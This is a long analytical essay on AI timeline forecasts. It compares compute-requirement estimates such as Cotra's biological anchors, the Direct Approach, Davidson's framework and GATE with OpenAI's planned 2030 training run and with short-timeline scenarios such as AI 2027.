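Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejects the method itself. He argues that how much computation a task takes depends on how it is done, and that brains and evolution do it differently from any AI engineers will build, so their computation does not bound what AI will need. He expected a new kind of algorithm to make the estimates irrelevant. Nobody could build a working aeroplane in 1900 but many people could by 1920, and extrapolating from steady yearly improvements in earlier machines would not have predicted this. He also thought timelines had to be shorter than Cotra's, because if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first.

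Holden Karnofsky defended the method in the Cold Takes post *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He accepts most of the specific criticisms but still finds the estimate useful for showing which dates are too early or too late to be likely. Cotra's report is consistent with this reading, since she gave a 90 percent probability that the compute in the evolution anchor, or less, would be enough.

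If the anchors are only bounds, they are little help in judging whether a run of 6e33 FLOP is enough. Training runs have already passed the lower bound, and the upper bound is 17 million times larger than 6e33. Yudkowsky's objection mostly weakens the claim that OpenAI's plan is too small, because a new kind of algorithm could make a far smaller run sufficient. It gives no reason to think the plan is large enough, because he doesn't estimate how much compute is needed.

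Alexander thinks events have mostly supported Cotra's view on this point. No new paradigm had appeared by early 2026, and AI had kept improving in a roughly predictable way as computation grew. The exception was the arrival around 2024 of models that use much more computation while answering. He thinks this change was too small to explain the forecast's error.

*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a 2026 reply, presents the same change as one Yudkowsky had predicted. The forecast relied on a relation between training compute and performance, and the change altered that relation. GPT-5 needed less than ten times GPT-4's training compute, whereas earlier generations had needed about a hundred times their predecessor's. One commenter on the reply defended Cotra, arguing that computation spent on answering soon costs more than hiring a person, so it can't replace larger training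 runs for long. The disagreement matters for the comparison because a model that depends heavily on computation after its initial training may be better than its FLOP count would lead one to expect.

The reply mainly objects to averaging. A rough estimate built from five guesses, each wrong by a factor of two, will typically be wrong by a factor of less than five. But if the reasoning behind one guess has nothing to do with the subject, its error has no limit, and averaging it with other guesses hides the problem. The reply's example is the evolution anchor, in which nematodes do over 90 percent of the computation. According to *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, the economist David Roodman also disliked combining separate anchors and preferred a single model with two levels of training, one for a network's parameters and another for the choice of its design, which corresponds to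 evolution in nature. A reply to Roodman points out that Cotra's weights are probabilities that different stories are true, so combining them is legitimate even when the stories contradict each other.

Averaging the anchors makes little difference to the result. Alexander notes that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and they do here too. At threefold progress, the 1e29 run has about a 42 percent chance of being enough under the medium-horizon anchor alone, compared with 40 percent under all the anchors together. But if the medium-horizon anchor is badly wrong, the cancellation doesn't make the estimate reliable.

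The evidence on that anchor is hard to interpret. Alexander argues that progress in AI has already ruled out the short-horizon anchor, because the evaluation group METR found that models could complete tasks that take people hours, yet those models weren't transformative. But METR measures the length of tasks a finished model can do, whereas Cotra's horizon is the length of the examples a model needs in training. Models that learned mainly by predicting the next word, with later practice on longer tasks, now often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more. That looks more like evidence that training mostly on short examples can teach models to do long tasks, which supports the short-horizon anchor.

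### Alexander's review of the forecast

By Alexander's account, Cotra's model was about twenty years too late even though its assumptions were mostly sound. Cotra was close on how much companies would spend and how fast chips would become cheaper, but she left out longer training runs and, above all, underestimated algorithmic progress. As a result, her model had effective compute, the combined gain from more computation and better algorithms, growing about 3.6 times a year. Epoch AI measured 10.7 times, roughly the product of 3.6 for computation alone and 3 for algorithms.

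Other critics had also questioned the algorithmic estimate. Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger, argued that the whole model depended on assuming that chips would keep getting cheaper, and added in passing that the algorithmic estimate relied on a single paper. Alexander thinks only the second criticism was right. The first hardly matters for OpenAI's plan, since its hardware can be estimated from the planned gigawatts and chips that NVIDIA already sells. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, predicted that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed. He also thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for the pace of progress instead of ranges.

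A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested a less innocent explanation, that social pressure may have fixed a respectable date in advance. If Cotra had used a higher rate of algorithmic progress, she would then have adjusted something else to keep the date. The commenter noted that she later moved her forecast in the same direction as general opinion, and that by her own account most of the change came from further thought and conversation. Alexander answered that Cotra had used the only study of algorithmic progress she could have, so she had little room to adjust that figure. The commenter replied that her 2022 update had shortened the timeline through about five other changes, so she had plenty of room to adjust other parts of the model.

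The claim about unconscious motives can't be tested, as the commenter admits. The exchange still bears on the 40 percent figure. The measured threefold progress replaces one of Cotra's inputs, but the horizon lengths and weights are still her judgements from 2020. Her 2022 update changed the horizons in a way that makes a 2030 run more likely to be enough.

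## What do other estimates of the compute required say?

Cotra based her estimate on brains and evolution. Other researchers have since used different methods, and their central estimates range from less than GPT-4's training compute to about a billion times that of the largest training run so far. Several of these researchers borrowed her numbers, so the estimates add less evidence than their variety suggests.

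### The Direct Approach

The Direct Approach, which Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) present in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, doesn't rely on biology. It assumes that if an expert can't tell a model's work from a human's, the model is at least as competent at that work. In their chess example, a grandmaster needs to see 250 moves to tell a program from another grandmaster. Most games end sooner, so the program probably plays at about grandmaster level. For language, the equivalent measure is how many tokens an expert has to read to tell that a model wrote the text.

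Scaling laws connect that length to training compute. The Chinchilla study, by researchers at DeepMind, fitted this relation:

loss = E + A ÷ N^0.34 + B ÷ D^0.28

Loss is a model's average surprise at the next token of human text, N is the number of parameters in the model, D is the number of tokens in its training data, and A and B are constants. E is the surprise that would remain for a perfect predictor, because human writing is partly unpredictable. The other two terms shrink as the model and its data grow, and their sum is the gap between the model and a perfect imitation of human writers.

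The gap is also the average evidence per token about who wrote the text. An ideal judge who starts at even odds and wants to be 90 percent sure needs about 1.76 units of evidence, or about 1.76 ÷ gap tokens. Human judges need more text. The median guess in Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* is that an expert needs 53 times as much as an ideal judge.

The remaining input is how long a model must go undetected to count as transformative. Epoch AI chose a range of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, with a middle value of about 21,000. It based the range on the length of scientific papers, which average about 5,600 tokens, because it considers automating science a likely way for AI to become transformative. With the middle values, the calculation goes:

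- 21,000 ÷ 53 ≈ 400 tokens for an ideal judge
- 1.76 ÷ 400 ≈ 0.0044, the largest gap allowed
- the cheapest model with that gap has about 1.8e15 parameters and trains on 4.7e18 tokens
- 6 × 1.8e15 × 4.7e18 ≈ 5e34 FLOP, with 2023 algorithms

This is an upper bound because a model can do a task very well without resembling a person, as Go programs do. Epoch AI thinks the true requirement is probably no more than a few orders of magnitude lower, as long as AI keeps its present form. To allow for this, it moves each estimate two-sevenths of the way toward 1e25 FLOP, measured in orders of magnitude, which lowers 5e34 to about 9e31. It also raises the figure somewhat because training runs of about 1e25 FLOP had not produced transformative AI.

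The bound is extremely sensitive to its inputs. Under the fitted law, doubling the required length of text multiplies the compute by about 90, and a tenfold increase multiplies it by 3 million. A model that could pass for a scientist over one average paper would need about 9e30 FLOP, thousands of times less than the 5e34 for 21,000 tokens. Epoch AI's range for the length alone changes the compute by 13 orders of magnitude. A slower judge lowers the compute just as sharply, and nobody had measured the judge's slowness when Barnett and Besiroglu wrote. They proposed an experiment where people try to tell model text from human text, which would narrow the estimate considerably.

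The law may not hold at that scale. DeepMind fitted it to models trained on ordinary internet text, and the calculation uses 4.7e18 tokens, nearly 10,000 times the distinct text on the public web. A commenter on *A proposed method for forecasting TAI*, Barnett's post introducing the method, pointed out that the law doesn't account for data quality. Developers have probably used most scientific papers already, so more text might keep lowering the loss without making a model better at science. According to Convergence Analysis' *Now this is forecasting*, Epoch AI also tried to reproduce DeepMind's fit in 2024 and found inconsistencies in the published data.

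Barnett's estimates were looser than the formula's. Assuming 2022 algorithms, he gave 1e40 FLOP as a reasonable hard upper bound and 1e30 to 1e35 FLOP as his central estimate. He thought the approach would most likely prove useless for forecasting, but that existing models were probably worse.

Epoch AI combined the compute requirement with projections of spending, chips and algorithms to estimate when transformative AI will arrive. The current version, whose inputs date from October 2023, has a median of 2029, with a 10 percent chance by 2025 and a 90 percent chance by 2084. Since 2025 has passed without transformative AI, removing that 10 percent moves the median to about 2030.

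The estimated date of transformative AI depends heavily on spending. Epoch AI assumes that the cost of the largest training run grows by 146 to 246 percent a year from $61 million in 2023. The middle of that range gives about $40 billion in 2029, close to the $35 billion that 9 gigawatts for 100 days would cost OpenAI. An earlier version of the model, which assumed slower growth in spending, had a median of 2036. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* kept that version's compute requirement but replaced its assumptions about spending and algorithms with forecasts from a tournament on existential risk. The median moved to 2052 with the experts' forecasts and to 2065 with those of the superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction.

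### Davidson's framework

Cotra asked when one model would be able to transform the economy. Tom Davidson's 2023 report, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, also for Open Philanthropy, examined the progress leading up to that point. He measured it by the share of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, that AI could readily do. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably adapt their work to the AI within a year if they made it a priority.

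His best guess is that AI able to do every cognitive task needs 1e36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and AI able to do 20 percent of them needs 1e32. He took the first figure from Cotra's distribution. It is about seven times the 1.5e35 that her anchors and weights seem to imply, a small difference on a scale this wide.

Davidson estimates the gap between the two figures at four orders of magnitude, and he considers anything from one to eight plausible. GPT-3 used about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and he guessed that two more jumps of that size might cover the gap, which would make it about five orders of magnitude. Comparisons between brain size and ability in people and animals suggest only one or two. If a fifth of tasks can be learned from examples lasting seconds but the rest need examples lasting months, the gap is more than five orders of magnitude.

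Investment rises before AI reaches the full requirement because partial automation is already valuable. The world pays workers roughly $50 trillion a year, so AI that could do a fifth of their work would be worth about $10 trillion a year. When Davidson wrote, annual investment in AI software and hardware was in the tens of billions of dollars. He assumed that investors would "wake up" once AI could readily automate 6 percent of tasks. Developers would then put a fast-growing share of the world's chips into the largest run, total spending on chips would double about every three years, and spending on hardware research would grow 17 percent a year instead of 4 percent.

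Partly capable AI also speeds up its own development by doing some of the research on chips and algorithms. In Davidson's simulations, this cuts the time from 20 to 100 percent automation by a factor of about 2.5, and the median time is three years. His median date for full automation is 2043, ten years before Cotra's, even though he used the same distribution for the compute required. His date is earlier because he allowed more spending on the largest training run, counted the speed-up from automation, and let developers reach full automation sooner by using enormous amounts of computation to run the AI.

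Investors may have recognized AI's economic potential earlier than Davidson assumed. Doing 6 percent of the world's paid work would be worth about $3 trillion a year, while OpenAI had revenue of less than $6 billion a quarter in early 2026 and planned to spend $750 billion on computing. The comparison is only suggestive, because revenue understates what the models could do if companies fully adapted to them. Spending could also rise much higher. Davidson capped the cost of the largest run at about 1 percent of world output, or more than $1 trillion, which is about 30 times the cost of a $35 billion run.

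Forecast dates depend heavily on the assumed compute requirement. A commenter on Barnett's post entered requirements of 1e30 and 1e35 FLOP into Davidson's model and got 2029 and 2044, respectively. Doubling the assumed return on software research narrowed the range to 2027–2033.

### GATE

The most recent of these estimates is in Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how automation would affect the world economy. It follows Davidson in linking training compute to the share of tasks AI can do. By default, automating every task takes 10^36.5 FLOP (about 3e36), and users can set this value anywhere from 1e33 to 1e41. Epoch AI took both the default and the range from Cotra.

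Cotra's figures assume 2020 algorithms, but *GATE* counts effective compute relative to software at the start of 2025, and Epoch AI carried over her 3e36 FLOP without converting it. If algorithms improve threefold a year, 3e36 FLOP with 2025 software is equivalent to about 8e38 with 2020 algorithms, so full automation in *GATE* requires about 240 times as much compute as in Cotra's estimate. If the number was meant in Cotra's units, 3e36 is the right figure for comparison.

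In *GATE*, the share of tasks AI can automate stays at 10 percent until compute reaches about 4e30 FLOP. It then rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, reaching 100 percent at the compute required for full automation. After five years of threefold annual software progress, a 1e29 FLOP run in 2030 is equivalent to 2.4e31 FLOP with 2025 software, enough to automate about 22 percent of tasks.

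Running the model for longer on each task can make up for some of the missing training. Epoch AI assumes that using 100 times as much computation to run a model improves it as much as using ten times as much to train it, up to a limit of 100,000 times. At that limit, the model from the 2030 training run could do about 60 percent of tasks, though the extra computation might cost more than the work was worth.

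Full automation is out of reach on the default settings. Epoch AI caps software gains after 2025 at a factor of 10,000 in one part of the paper and 100,000 in another. Even with those gains, a 100-day run on OpenAI's whole 30-gigawatt fleet would be 60 to 600 times too small. A larger fleet would help only up to a point, because delays inside the training cluster would cap a run at 1e32 FLOP or less, according to Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*. A requirement of 1e36 FLOP is therefore reachable only if algorithms improve at least 10,000-fold.

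AI investment in *GATE* is large even though this requirement is distant. Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that the best level for 2025 would have been $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output and 50 times Stargate's $500 billion. Automating all work would capture much of the roughly $50 trillion a year paid to workers, which justifies spending heavily to reach full automation sooner. The returns also start early, since growth can exceed 20 percent a year once AI can do 30 percent of tasks.

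Potlogea and Ho don't fully trust the result. Even when they assumed that developers capture little of the benefit of their research and that investors doubt full automation is possible, the best level of investment fell only to about 15 percent of world output. They can't say exactly why actual investment is so much lower. One likely reason is that the calculation maximises consumption for the whole world, while a company cares about the part it can charge for. In the model, the world economy also grows 23 percent in 2027, which they thought extremely unlikely. The $25 trillion figure is therefore weak evidence about how much OpenAI should spend, but it does show that a high compute requirement is compatible with very large early investment.

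### Low estimates from the brain

At the other extreme, Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, gave a 75 percent chance that one gaming PC could run an AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann, at human speed. He assumed that somebody already knew how to build such an AI and had spent a few years making the code efficient.

Like Cotra, Byrnes estimates the brain's computing speed from its synapses, but he uses lower values and gets at most 1e14 FLOP/s, a tenth of her central estimate. The best graphics chip for gaming PCs at the time could do 8.3e13 FLOP/s.

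He expects the real figure to be lower, because a computer would not have to imitate nerve cells. A laptop can multiply two numbers almost instantly, but would take far longer to simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator doing the same calculation. In December 2025 he added the example of a 1990 games console. Imitating it perfectly took a processor running at about 3 gigahertz, 1,000 times the console's own speed, while rougher imitations played the same games on 25-megahertz PCs.

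Training such an AI would take little compute too. A newborn takes 20 years to become a competent engineer, so learning uses about 20 times the computation of a year's work. For current language models, training may use several hundred million times as much as a year's work. At 1e14 FLOP/s, 20 years is 6e22 FLOP, about 1/300 of the compute used to train GPT-4. One gigawatt of Rubin chips could do that in half a minute, if the learning could be divided among so many chips.

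Byrnes's main doubt is that researchers might miss some principle that makes the brain efficient and have to make up for it with scale. That is roughly the situation today, since nobody has the algorithm he describes. His estimate is therefore weak evidence on whether a 1e29 run using current methods would be enough. It does imply that somebody with far less computing power than OpenAI could make a breakthrough.

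Jacob Cannell's 2022 estimate applies to existing methods. He argued that the ability of a network, whether biological or artificial, depends mainly on the total computation it has done while learning. He estimated that a honeybee's brain performs 1e17 operations over its life, close to the 5e17 used to train an early image classifier. A raven's brain performs 2e22, close to the 5e22 used to train a system that played Minecraft. A human brain performs about 1e25 by adulthood. From the growth of training runs, he predicted that AI would match people between 2026 and 2032, and he gave a 75 percent chance of AGI by 2032.

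GPT-4 passed 1e25 FLOP in 2023, and Grok 4 used about 50 times that amount, but neither transformed the economy. Cannell's forecast has therefore failed if it meant that 1e25 FLOP is enough by itself. But he allowed that new algorithms might also be necessary, and he expected researchers to find them quickly once they had enough computing power to experiment. If 1e25 FLOP is only the point at which AGI becomes possible, the forecast can still come true.

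### All the estimates on one scale

Before any conversion, the estimates of the compute required for full automation from Cotra, Davidson and *GATE* are within a factor of about 20 of each other. They are this close because all three use Cotra's distribution, so they count as one estimate. Byrnes and Cannell made their own calculations, but they started from the same facts about synapses as Cotra's lifetime anchor. Their estimates differ from hers mainly because they expect machines to learn about as efficiently as brains, while she allowed for 1,000 times more computation.

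Only the Direct Approach has a separate basis. Its upper bound comes to about 1e36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, the same as Davidson's figure. The match is probably luck, because the range of possible inputs is so wide.

The table converts each requirement to 2020-algorithm FLOP, assuming threefold algorithmic progress a year, and compares it with a 1e29 FLOP run in 2030. The last column repeats the comparison assuming slower progress, with the necessary compute halving every two years. Byrnes's figure is missing because it is for an algorithm that doesn't exist yet and so can't be converted.

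| Estimate | Stated FLOP | Year of algorithms | 2020-algorithm FLOP | 2030 run, threefold progress | 2030 run, slower progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cannell, human lifetime | 1e25 | 2022 | 9e25 | 70 million times above | 160,000 times above |
| Barnett, central range | 1e30 to 1e35 | 2022 | 9e30 to 9e35 | within | within, near the bottom |
| Davidson, 20% of tasks | 1e32 | 2020 | 1e32 | 60 times above | 30 times below |
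| Direct Approach, reduced by Epoch AI | 9e31 | 2023 | 2e33 | 2.5 times above | 80 times below |
| Cotra, median | 1.5e35 | 2020 | 1.5e35 | 25 times below | 50,000 times below |
| Davidson, all tasks | 1e36 | 2020 | 1e36 | 170 times below | 300,000 times below |
| Direct Approach, upper bound | 5e34 | 2023 | 1e36 | 230 times below | 40,000 times below |
| *GATE*, if in Cotra's units | 3e36 | 2020 | 3e36 | 500 times below | 1 million times below |
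| *GATE*, as defined | 3e36 | 2025 | 8e38 | 130,000 times below | 6 million times below |

With threefold progress, the run is well past Davidson's level for automating 20 percent of tasks, and it could do about 55 percent if the share rises evenly with each tenfold increase in compute. It is slightly above the reduced Direct Approach figure, but 25 times below Cotra's median and at least 170 times below the requirements for full automation in Davidson's framework and *GATE*. The range in *GATE* includes the run only if *GATE*'s figures are in Cotra's units.

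Davidson assumed slower progress, with algorithms doubling in efficiency only every two and a half years. At that pace, the run would be 60 times below the level he set for even 20 percent automation, instead of 60 times above it.

The size of the run matters less. A run of 2.5e28 FLOP, which a tenth of a 15-gigawatt fleet could complete in 100 days, would fall slightly below the reduced Direct Approach figure, but the order of the threefold column would otherwise stay the same. A run of 1e29 FLOP also doesn't look unusually large for 2030. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* puts the largest runs at about 1.3e27 FLOP in 2026 and 2e28 in 2028, so reaching 1e29 in 2030 would take a further fivefold increase. It also forecasts that the 2028 model will be short of training data by a factor of 4.5, which would reduce the benefit of the extra computation.

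The Direct Approach can also estimate how long a text the 2030 model could write and still pass for a human expert. If better algorithms count as extra compute, the fitted law gives about 9,000 tokens with threefold progress and 4,000 with the slower pace. The average scientific paper, at 5,600 tokens, falls between the two.

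## How much compute do short-timeline forecasts assume?

Most forecasters who expect AI to take over AI research before about 2030 look at how much models have improved as compute grew, and extend that trend until models can do a researcher's job. Few start from estimates of the brain's compute. The training runs in their forecasts use between 2e27 and 8e28 FLOP and finish in 2027 or 2028. OpenAI's large run around 2030, at roughly 1e29 FLOP, would be slightly bigger than the largest of these. In the most detailed forecast, the leading company has about as much computing power at the end of 2027 as OpenAI would have if it met its own target for that year.

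### The training runs

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential early case for short timelines in 2024 in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. The compute used for the largest training runs had been roughly tripling each year. He thought runs would very likely reach 100 times GPT-4's compute by the end of 2027, on a cluster costing tens of billions of dollars, and could plausibly reach 1,000 times, on one costing more than $100 billion. GPT-4 took 2.1e25 FLOP to train, so these runs would use about 2e27 to 2e28 FLOP.

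Romeo Dean's compute forecast for AI 2027 assumes more compute. In the scenario, a fictional leading company trains Agent-0 with 1e27 FLOP by May 2025, Agent-1 with 4e27 by February 2026, and Agent-2 with 2e28 by March 2027. Agent-3 and Agent-4 continue from Agent-2 and add 1e28 each, so the sequence from Agent-2 onwards totals 4e28 by December 2027. Dean counts in FP16. Counted in FP8, as in the estimates for OpenAI's 2030 run, the figures double to 4e28 for Agent-2 and 8e28 for that sequence.

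Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, argued in 2025 that existing trends would lead to a training run of about 2e28 FLOP around 2028. He estimated that the run would cost about $6 billion, on a cluster costing about $60 billion.

The table converts these runs to 2020-algorithm FLOP at threefold algorithmic progress a year.

| Run | Year | FLOP | 2020-algorithm FLOP | Compared with a 1e29 run in 2030 |
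|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, very likely | 2027 | 2e27 | 4e30 | 1,300 times smaller |
| Aschenbrenner, plausible | 2027 | 2e28 | 4e31 | 130 times smaller |
| Agent-2, in FP8 | 2027 | 4e28 | 9e31 | 70 times smaller |
| Agent-2 to Agent-4, in FP8 | 2027 | 8e28 | 2e32 | 30 times smaller |
| Todd | 2028 | 2e28 | 1e32 | 45 times smaller |

The raw FLOP counts of the larger runs are within a factor of five of OpenAI's, so most of the difference in the last column comes from the three extra years of better algorithms. All the runs are far below Cotra's median requirement of 1.5e35. The larger ones are close to the 1e32 that Davidson thought would be enough to automate a fifth of cognitive tasks.

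### The fleet behind the runs

Dean built his forecast from the supply of chips. In AI 2027, the world's stock of AI computing power grows 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. Chips become 1.35 times as efficient each year, and factories make about 1.65 times as many. Dean expected the supply of fast memory and the capacity to package it with processors to limit production. The leading company's share of this computing power also rises, from about 5 percent to as much as 20 percent, so its computing power grows 3.4-fold a year.

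Dean used OpenAI as his example of the leading company, so the forecast is easy to check. The OpenAI averages in the table are midpoints between Epoch AI's year-end estimates.

| | Leading company in AI 2027 (H100-equivalents) | OpenAI (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| Average for 2024 | 250,000 | about 245,000 |
| Average for 2025 | 1 million | about 1.1 million |
| Average for 2026 | 4 million | about 4.4 million, with 5 to 6 GW at the end of the year |
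| End of 2027 | 15 to 20 million, using about 10 GW | about 20 million, with 12 GW, half of it Rubin |
| End of 2030 | no forecast | about 74 million, with 30 GW of Rubin |

The first two rows match closely, even though Dean published his forecast in April 2025. The last three OpenAI figures depend on forecasts. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that some outside analysts expected OpenAI to have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of the year. It also used 12 gigawatts as an example of the "low double-digit" capacity that OpenAI forecast for 2027.

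OpenAI has also spent more than Dean expected. His usage forecast has the leading company spending $12.5 billion on compute in 2025 and $30 billion in 2026, while OpenAI spent about $16 billion in 2025 and planned to spend $50 billion in 2026. Dean expected the leading company's revenue to be about $45 billion in 2026, and Anthropic's sales were running at about that annual rate by May 2026, according to Epoch AI.

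The forecast looks weaker from 2027. OpenAI's existing fleet and named sites will supply only about 3 gigawatts by the end of that year. If OpenAI can't rent enough elsewhere, its fleet will fall behind the one Dean forecasts when the scenario's main events take place.

If OpenAI meets its target, it will have about as much computing power at the end of 2027 as Dean's leading company. Its 2030 fleet would have about four times as much. But in the scenario, the company has built superintelligence by the end of 2027, before OpenAI's extra capacity would arrive.

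### What the rest of the fleet does

Even in the scenario, the training runs take a minority of the compute. This is how Dean divides it in AI 2027:

| Use | 2024 | Last quarter of 2027 | All of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 20% | 24% |
| Generating synthetic data | 20% | 22% | 23% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 35% | 27% |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 6% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 13% | 17% |
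| Monitoring AI systems | 2% | 4% | 3% |

The last column weights Dean's quarterly shares by the size of the fleet. Experiments use more compute over the year than training does, because once AI does the research, there are more ideas than chips to test them. Running the AI researchers takes comparatively little compute: in the last quarter of 2027, 6 percent of the fleet runs 600,000 copies of a model at 430 tokens per second each. Dean assumes that the company will have designed a chip for this work with about twice as much memory bandwidth per unit of computing power as an H100. A company without such a chip would need to run fewer copies or run them more slowly.

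Agent-2, Agent-3 and Agent-4 together use about a quarter of the compute that the leading company has in 2026 and 2027. A forecast of this kind therefore assumes a large fleet of chips, even though the decisive training run is much smaller than the fleet could support.

Dean probably assigned too much compute to training runs and too little to experiments. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent only about 7 percent of its 2024 compute budget on final training runs and far more on other research. Some of the gap exists because Dean's 40 percent for training also covers work such as failed attempts and post-training, which is the further training a model gets after it has learned to predict text.

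Dean expected the share of compute used to serve customers to fall from 33 percent in 2024 to 28 percent in 2026, but OpenAI's accounts suggest that its share has risen to 40 or 50 percent. OpenAI has about as much compute as Dean expected, but less of it is available for research. It could free up more by turning customers away, though that would reduce the revenue that pays for its chips.

### From compute to capability

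Short-timeline forecasts need a way to estimate how capable a training run of a given size will be. Situational Awareness does this by counting orders of magnitude. Aschenbrenner estimated that compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow by about half an order of magnitude a year, so a 2027 run would gain two or three orders over GPT-4 from compute and about two from algorithms. His headline figure, a 100,000-fold increase in effective compute, assumes three orders from compute.

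Leopold Aschenbrenner compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a clever high-school student, and reasoned that another jump of the same size would produce models that could work as AI researchers. He also expected gains from "unhobbling", his term for removing obvious limitations, for example by giving a model tools or letting it reason step by step.

Aschenbrenner's prediction about unhobbling has held up well, since reasoning models and AI agents arrived soon after he wrote. The school comparison is the weak step, because nobody had measured how much effective compute separates a high-school student from a researcher. Aschenbrenner called the comparison imperfect. He also warned that developers were running out of text. By the Chinchilla formula, a 2e28 FLOP training run needs about 260 trillion tokens, 17 times the 15 trillion used for Meta's Llama 3. He expected researchers to find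 ways for models to learn more from each token, as a person does by working through a textbook slowly.

AI 2027 takes its dates from a separate forecast by the same team, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete, and doesn't derive capability from FLOP in this way. That forecast puts a superhuman coder in March 2027, around the time Agent-2 finishes training. AI then speeds up research. Dean gives the factor as 4 in the first quarter of 2027, 10 in the second, 50 in the third and 2,000 in the fourth.

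These research speedups matter more than the size of the runs. A quarter of research at four times the normal speed is worth one ordinary year, so the first three quarters of 2027 add up to 1 + 2.5 + 12.5 = 16 ordinary years of progress. If algorithms improve threefold in an ordinary year, they would improve by a factor of about 43 million over those three quarters. That would put Agent-4 past the median of Cotra's long-horizon anchor, although she thought algorithms could improve by at most a factor of 10,000 after 2020 under that anchor.

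So someone could accept a very high compute requirement for superintelligence and still find the scenario possible. The scenario assumes that about 4e28 FLOP is enough to produce a superhuman coder, and that this coder would then speed up research by a very large factor. The second assumption is more doubtful, because researchers have to test ideas on a limited number of chips and then train a new model before any improvement takes effect.

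The scenario's authors have since revised both steps. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts the arrival of an Automated Coder, an AI system that can take over all the coding work of a leading AI company. The model's starting point is the time horizon that METR measures, which is the length of task, timed by how long a skilled person takes, that an AI system completes with a given rate of success. The calculation has four steps:

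- fit the growth of time horizons to the growth of effective compute;
- guess what time horizon an Automated Coder would have;
- read off the effective compute at which the trend reaches it;
- simulate compute, staff and AI assistance to find the year in which a company gets there.

Most of the progress in the simulations comes from better software rather than bigger runs. The new model gave a median of 2032 for a superhuman coder, compared with 2027 or 2028 in the older model, mainly because AI speeds up research less in the new model before coding is fully automated.

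The forecast depends heavily on one parameter, which sets whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that changing this parameter can move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's simpler model has 8 parameters instead of 33.

In a mid-2026 update, the AI Futures Project added two other ways of setting the requirement. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company, and the other, which the group prefers, extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the work on the original scenario, estimated the current uplift at 2. He assumed that the excess over 1 doubles every five months and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The excess would then have to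 grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from mid-2026, an Automated Coder would arrive in spring 2028.

The current uplift is hard to measure. Anthropic's staff estimated it at 4 in an April 2026 survey. A METR study found 1.04 to 1.2, but METR warned that this was probably too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 would delay the Automated Coder by about a year.

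The three methods gave similar dates, which made the group somewhat more confident. But the same people chose the inputs for all three, so the methods are less independent than they look, and the group acknowledges that it may have unconsciously favoured its existing views. Its members still disagree. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), while his colleague Brendan Halstead gives a 60 percent chance by January 2030 and 80 percent by January 2035. All these forecasts assume that companies go as fast as the technology allows and that no government slows them down.

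The AI Futures Model's dates for the Automated Coder imply a rough FLOP count, though the model doesn't have a fixed one. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* puts the largest training run of 2028 at about 2e28 FLOP, and OpenAI could do a run of about 1e29 FLOP around 2030. An Automated Coder built between 2028 and 2030 would therefore come from a run of roughly 2e28 to 1e29 FLOP.

Older models that assume a high compute requirement can also give early dates. According to the AI Futures Project, Davidson's framework puts AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s once its inputs reflect the actual growth of compute and algorithms since he wrote. This faster progress moves the date about a decade earlier without lowering the compute requirement.

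### Why the period up to 2030 may be decisive

Todd expects AI to become good enough to contribute substantially to AI research while compute and the research workforce are growing fastest. He thinks that growth will slow between about 2028 and 2032, and that by then either AI will be speeding up its own development or paying for its own expansion, or progress will slow. He put the chance of each of these two outcomes at about one half, though he said his estimate of the first moved between 30 and 80 percent from day to day.

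Money is the first obstacle. Todd thought companies could afford the 2e28 run of 2028 out of profits and growing revenue, but ten times more would take hundreds of billions of dollars of investment, and the step after that would take trillions. Electricity is also a limit. At early 2025 sales rates, AI chips would use more than 4 percent of US electricity by 2028, and a further tenfold increase would push that past 40 percent. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC could comfortably make five times as many AI chips as it did then, but fifty times as many would be very hard. The research workforce has limits too, since OpenAI had already grown from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025.

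OpenAI's plan is close to the first of those tenfold steps. Ten times 2e28 is 2e29, the upper end of what a large run could use in 2030. OpenAI expects to spend about $750 billion on compute by then, which would sustain the fast growth until about the end of the decade. Another tenfold increase in the fleet would require 300 gigawatts with the same chips, nearly a quarter of current US generating capacity.

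The slowdown could be more gradual than "bottleneck" suggests. Epoch AI also expects compute growth to slow but sees no reason to expect progress to stop. A company that spends the same amount every year still adds chips for several years, and each year's chips are better.

Todd calculated that a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which took about two and a half years, would take more than 14 years if growth fell to 50 percent a year. That is right if compute and algorithms together improve by 50 percent a year, but if each improves by 50 percent, the leap would take a little over seven years. In that case, AI that narrowly missed the threshold in 2030 could still reach it later in the 2030s.

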